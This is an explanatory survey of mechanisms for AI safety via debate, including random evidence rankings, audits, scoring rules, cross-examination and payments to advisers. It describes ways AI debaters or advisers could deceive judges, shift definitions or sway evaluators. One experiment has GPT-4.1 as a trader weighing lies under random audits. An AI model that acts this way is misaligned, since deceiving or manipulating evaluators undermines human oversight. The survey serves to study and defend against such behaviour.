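In one example, a politician asks two economists who favor opposite answers whether minimum-wage increases have usually gone with higher or lower productivity. Of 40 relevant historical cases, 32 support one economist and 8 support the other, but the politician doesn't know which economist has the 32 and has time to check only four cases from each. An economist who submits a case that doesn't support their answer loses immediately, so neither has a reason to lie, but both can easily find four cases that do.

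The politician could announce that cases from countries with seven-letter names will count for more. The length of a name has nothing to do with wages, but the economist with 32 cases is more likely to have some that qualify.

The judge can apply the same idea more systematically by publishing a randomly ordered list of everything either side might submit. The side whose submission ranks higher wins. Each debater's best strategy is to submit its highest-ranked valid option, whatever the opponent does. The wrong side wins only if it has the highest-ranked valid option, so its chance of winning equals its share of all valid options.

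If the politician asked each economist for one case, the one with 8 cases would win 20% of the time. When the politician asks for four, that economist wins only about 0.2% of the time, because 8 cases make 70 different sets of four and the other economist's 32 cases make 35,960.

If each economist knows which cases the other has, the politician can use an even better rule. For each economist, the politician highlights about one in 222 of the possible sets at random, and a highlighted set beats any set that isn't highlighted. For every pair of highlighted sets, the politician tosses a coin in advance and publishes which one wins. The economist with 32 cases has about 162 highlighted sets on average, and the other usually has none. Even if the other has two, each of the 162 has a one-in-four chance of beating both, so the first economist can almost certainly find one that beats both. This rule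 picks the right economist at least 99.99% of the time.

Heckett and Conitzer prove general versions of both results. If the right side has *r* times as many options as the wrong side, a random ranking lets the wrong side win at most one debate in *r* + 1. If the debaters know each other's options, the lowest possible error shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of *r*. If they don't, there are games in which every rule has an error of at least 1/(2*r*). For *r* = 100, the random ranking's error is at most about 1%, and in those games every rule's error is at least 0.5%.

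Designing a perfect rule is much harder than using a good random one. A computer can calculate a given rule's error in polynomial time, but deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Some of the best rules also require the debaters to randomise. In one of Heckett and Conitzer's examples, such a rule has an error of 5%, while any rule that lets each debater settle on a single argument has an error of at least 10%. The models Foster tested were bad at randomising, so a random ranking, which never requires it, would suit them better.

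The main limitation is that these rules reward the side with more evidence, which may not be the side that is right. For example, if one failed test outweighs a hundred passes, the wrong side has more evidence to submit. The judge also has to recognise false submissions, since a debater who can invent convincing evidence has an unlimited supply. In debates with several turns, the judge sees only what the debaters said, not how they would have replied to a different opening, so it can't enforce every rule. Heckett and Conitzer leave open whether their error bounds hold under that restriction.

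### Why a good rule can look arbitrary

In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) studied a smaller version of the problem. Five equally important facts each favor one of two debaters, and the listener wants the debater favored by at least three to win. The debaters can cite only facts that favor them, and the listener has time for two arguments in total.

Suppose only one debater speaks and wins by citing any two favorable facts. The listener makes a mistake in 10 of the 32 possible cases. Requiring both facts to come from the first three, or both from the last two, reduces the number of mistakes to 4. If both debaters cite one fact each at the same time, the best rule results in the equivalent of 5 mistakes. If one debater opens and the other replies, the best rule results in 3.

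Under that rule, the reply has to fit the opening. Fact 2 answers fact 1, but facts 1 and 3 do not answer each other, so whichever of those two comes first wins, although they are independent and equally important. The rule works because an opponent who can't give the required reply must lack that fact, so the listener learns that it favors the opening debater even though nobody mentioned it.

Both papers assume that the judge follows the announced rule. A judge who instead weighed the arguments independently would see one fact on each side and might declare a draw, which would remove the incentive to play truthfully. A program can apply such a rule exactly, but only if it can also determine which facts are true.

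### When judges catch too few lies

Suppose a liar gains *G* if the lie goes uncaught and loses *L* if it is caught. Random checks make honesty the better strategy when the chance of catching a lie exceeds *G*/(*G* + *L*), the threshold from the betting game. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) derives the same condition with an added term for the payoff lost by writing explanations, and reports an experiment with audits.

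GPT-4.1 played both a trader and a risk manager. The trader proposed a trade and made a few checkable claims about it, such as that it stayed within the risk limit. The manager audited 30% of the proposals by comparing their claims with the true values. The table compares the results with the formula's predictions, which assume that every audited lie is caught and ignore the cost of explanations.

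| *G* | *L* | Detection rate needed | Average gain from lying | Accepted trades that broke the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 1.1 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 4 | 20% | −0.5 | 0.0% |

Lying should have been advantageous in the first two rows, especially the second, but bad trades remained rare in all three. Checking more claims per audit made no clear difference either. The rate of bad trades was 0.6% when the manager checked one claim and 1.0% when it checked all four.

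The rate also stayed below 1% in runs with the first row's payoffs and no audits, which casts doubt on the strong deterrent effect that Bańka and Chudziak see in these results. They mention more deception when the temptation was high and nobody audited, but give no figures. More likely, the trader had not learned to exploit these payoffs because it had never been trained on them. About half of the trades were also compliant by design, so the trader had nothing to hide in those.

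The experiment better supports the idea that checkable claims help honest players. The manager approved more than 96% of compliant but borderline trades when the trader made such claims, and at most about 9% when it didn't. The design explains part of this gap, because the manager had a rule to reject most borderline proposals that came without claims.

### When a player can influence its own score

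Raising the penalty for lying works only if the player being scored can't sway the evaluator. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) analyses this problem for paid advisers. An adviser writes a report, someone uses it to make a decision, and an evaluator later sets the adviser's pay. The adviser may care about the decision, like a vendor who wants a contract. The report may also sway the evaluator, perhaps through persuasive wording.

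Suppose payments range from 0 to 1. Let *m* be the extra amount the adviser earns by being honest when nobody has influenced the evaluator, and let *D* be what the adviser gains elsewhere by misleading the decision maker. Let ε be the largest possible difference between the real evaluator's probability of any verdict and the uninfluenced evaluator's. Della Penna proves that honesty is the best strategy if *m* is greater than *D* + 2ε. ε is doubled because the evaluator's errors can both lower the pay for an honest report and raise the pay for a misleading one.

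Multiplying all payments by *c* changes the condition to *c*(*m* − 2ε) > *D*. If *m* is 0.3, *D* is 2 and ε is 5%, honesty pays once payments are more than ten times as large. If ε is 15% or more, no increase satisfies the condition. Larger payments can outweigh an adviser's interest in the decision but not its influence over the evaluator, because in the worst case they only increase the profit from saying what the evaluator favors.

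In debate training, a debater normally earns reward only for winning, so *D* is zero and there is no competing reward to exceed. Doubling every reward doubles both *G* and *L*, which leaves the threshold, *G*/(*G* + *L*), unchanged. Raising only the penalty for exposed lies lowers the threshold, but a judge who can be misled may impose that penalty on the honest side.

Random audits reduce the influence itself. If an uninfluenced evaluator sets the payment with probability *p*, ε falls to (1 − *p*)ε. With *m* at 0.3, *D* at zero and ε at 20%, honesty pays if *p* is above 25%. If the adviser can affect which reports get audited, it will mislead only when an audit is unlikely. These results are theorems, and the paper includes no experiments that test them. They also require an evaluator that the adviser can't influence, which may not exist for the hardest questions.

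Other advisers can sometimes fill that role. Suppose 21 advisers each have a clue that is right 70% of the time, and the majority decides. A single lie changes the decision about 3% of the time, so if pay depends only on the decision and whether it proves right, honesty adds at most 3% of the maximum payment. By Della Penna's formulas, paying each adviser for agreeing with the majority of the other 20 raises the gain from honesty to about 37%. The calculation assumes that the others are honest and make independent mistakes. Copies of one model often make the same mistake, and this rule would pay them for agreeing on it.

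### When words change their meaning

A debater can also avoid refutation by being vague. Suppose Alice claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She says three of them lie between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. Whichever number Bob challenges, she defends it by counting 5 in that range. Bob could ask what "between" means, but a complicated debate may contain more ambiguous terms than the judge has time to sort out.

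*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in debates between people about physics. In one debate, the dishonest side argued that an iceberg sinks lower when a trapped air bubble escapes, so it displaces more water and the water spills over. "The iceberg" meant the ice alone in one step and the ice with its air in another. The honest side struggled to explain this change in meaning within a few hundred characters.

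Their remedy is cross-examination, in which Bob may question a copy of Alice from the moment she made her claim. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument Bob will attack, so it can't choose the most convenient definition. If it excludes 5 from the second range, Bob attacks the second count. If it includes 5 there, he can attack the first count or show that she counted 5 twice. If several copies give different answers, he quotes the contradiction. The judge reads only what Bob quotes, so the questioning takes little of the judge's time.

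Barnes and colleagues prove that cross-examination extends what optimal debaters can settle from PSPACE to NEXP. Copies of a debater that can't communicate have to answer from one consistent account, like the two provers questioned about a map. The proof assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power and can predict each other's answers. The practical evidence is informal, since the researchers found the method promising in several physics debates but did not measure how much it improved judges' accuracy. People can only imitate being copied, for example by playing in teams of two, whereas a developer can rerun a language model from any earlier point in a transcript.

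The researchers suspect that their game has no equilibrium. They compare it to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical copies, where partners lose unless they choose the same move. A team that always chooses rock loses to paper, but if its members choose at random, they often pick different moves and lose anyway. Self-play on such a game could be unstable.

The judge's instructions might also hinder training. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that one debater was completely honest, so a debater proven to have lied even once would lose. This can make complete honesty the best strategy, but a debater that only lies less may get no more reward than before, in which case training can't move it towards honesty gradually. Cross-examination also doesn't help if neither debater can find the flaw in an argument.

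### When conceding never pays

In the debates run by Kenton and colleagues, the critic had nothing to gain by admitting that the solver was right. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020), the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski proposed a scoring rule that would sometimes make conceding the better choice. Two players take turns, and the judge scores each new statement as if nobody will refute it. A convincing rebuttal earns 1 point and takes 2 from the other player. A player who concedes neither gains nor loses points.

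In Demski's example, a person finds $100 and the first AI recommends buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, which brings the first AI's score to −2 and its own to 1. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten, and both scores become −1. The second AI then concedes, since another failed rebuttal could lower its score further.

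If a player has run out of true replies, a false one earns 1 point if the opponent doesn't expose it and 1 − 2 = −1 if the opponent does. *G* and *L* are therefore both 1, so, ignoring later turns, lying gains points on average only if the chance of exposure is below one half. If a refuted player lost only 1 point, as in a zero-sum game, *L* would be zero and lying would gain points on average unless exposure were certain.

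Demski assumed that every bad argument has an explanation of why it is bad. If debates usually continue long enough, a player who lies against an honest opponent gets refuted and would have done better to concede. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, though Demski noted that there might be others.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the rule could also discourage the honest player from speaking. Suppose the first player lies and the second can refute the lie, but the first then has a 60% chance of winning the judge back with another lie. Refuting the first lie earns 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so the second player concedes and the lie goes unchallenged. In an ordinary debate, conceding means losing, so the second player would speak up. Vojtěch Kovařík had raised a related worry about games in which both debaters lose if the judge ends up confused. A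 debater who notices a fatal but complicated flaw might not mention it, because the risk of confusing the judge could outweigh the better chance of winning.

Shah also argued that zero-sum scoring can be enough to reward honesty. This assumes that every dishonest argument has an honest rebuttal and that honest arguments soon reach a point nobody can convincingly deny. In a long enough debate, the honest side then gets the last word, and honesty is the only equilibrium.

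At the other extreme, suppose every honest argument also has a dishonest rebuttal that convinces the judge. Every statement, true or false, then has a convincing answer, and the players cannot tell from the game which statements are honest. For any honest strategy, a strategy that is sometimes dishonest scores just as well, so no scoring rule based on the judge's reactions can make honesty the only equilibrium.

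Demski agreed and added a note conceding that the post gives little reason to prefer non-zero-sum scoring. Demski still hoped that false rebuttals would be harder to find than true ones, so that training might reach the honest equilibrium even if dishonest equilibria existed. Demski roughly estimated that, for this to work, lying would have to be more than twice as hard as telling the truth.

Changing the points can therefore change how often a judge must recognise a lie, but it can't replace the judge's ability to do so. Suppose a critic like Bob gained 1 point for a successful objection and lost 3 for a rejected one. He would object only if he expected the judge to agree more than 75% of the time. This would discourage bluffs in front of a competent judge, but it would also discourage true objections that the judge finds hard to follow.

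Rewarding concessions might also let a developer penalise either player for lying, since both are supposed to be honest. The developer would have to detect the lying by some other means, such as examining a model's internal workings. In a debate with assigned answers, the same penalty would severely handicap the player who has to defend the false one.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Failure it addresses | Main cost or limit | Support |
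|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking (Heckett and Conitzer) | Both sides can fill their time with true evidence | Favors the side with more evidence, even if it is wrong | Theorem |
| Replies that must fit the opening (Glazer and Rubinstein) | The judge can hear only two arguments | The judge must follow a rule that looks arbitrary | Theorem about five facts |
| Random audits | Judges catch too few lies, or players sway them | Needs a reliable auditor and unpredictable timing | Theorem; one experiment that didn't show the predicted threshold |
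| Larger payments (Della Penna) | An adviser gains from misleading the decision maker | Doesn't help if the adviser can sway the evaluator too much | Theorem |
| Cross-examination (Barnes and colleagues) | Debaters shift their definitions | Training may be unstable | Theorem for unlimited debaters; informal tests with people |
| Points that favor conceding | Losing players keep lying | May silence true objections | Argument, largely withdrawn |
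| Stated probabilities | Neither side can locate a flaw | Rejects true claims with fragile support | Theorem; small models learned little |
| Word limits | Critics win through length | Leaves less room to explain subtle mistakes | Experiment |
| Mixed juries | One judge has a blind spot | Models share many mistakes | Theorem for independent errors; modest experimental gains |
| Verifier moves first | Provers send uninformative proofs | Training the verifier requires known answers | Theorem; experiments, mostly in mathematics |
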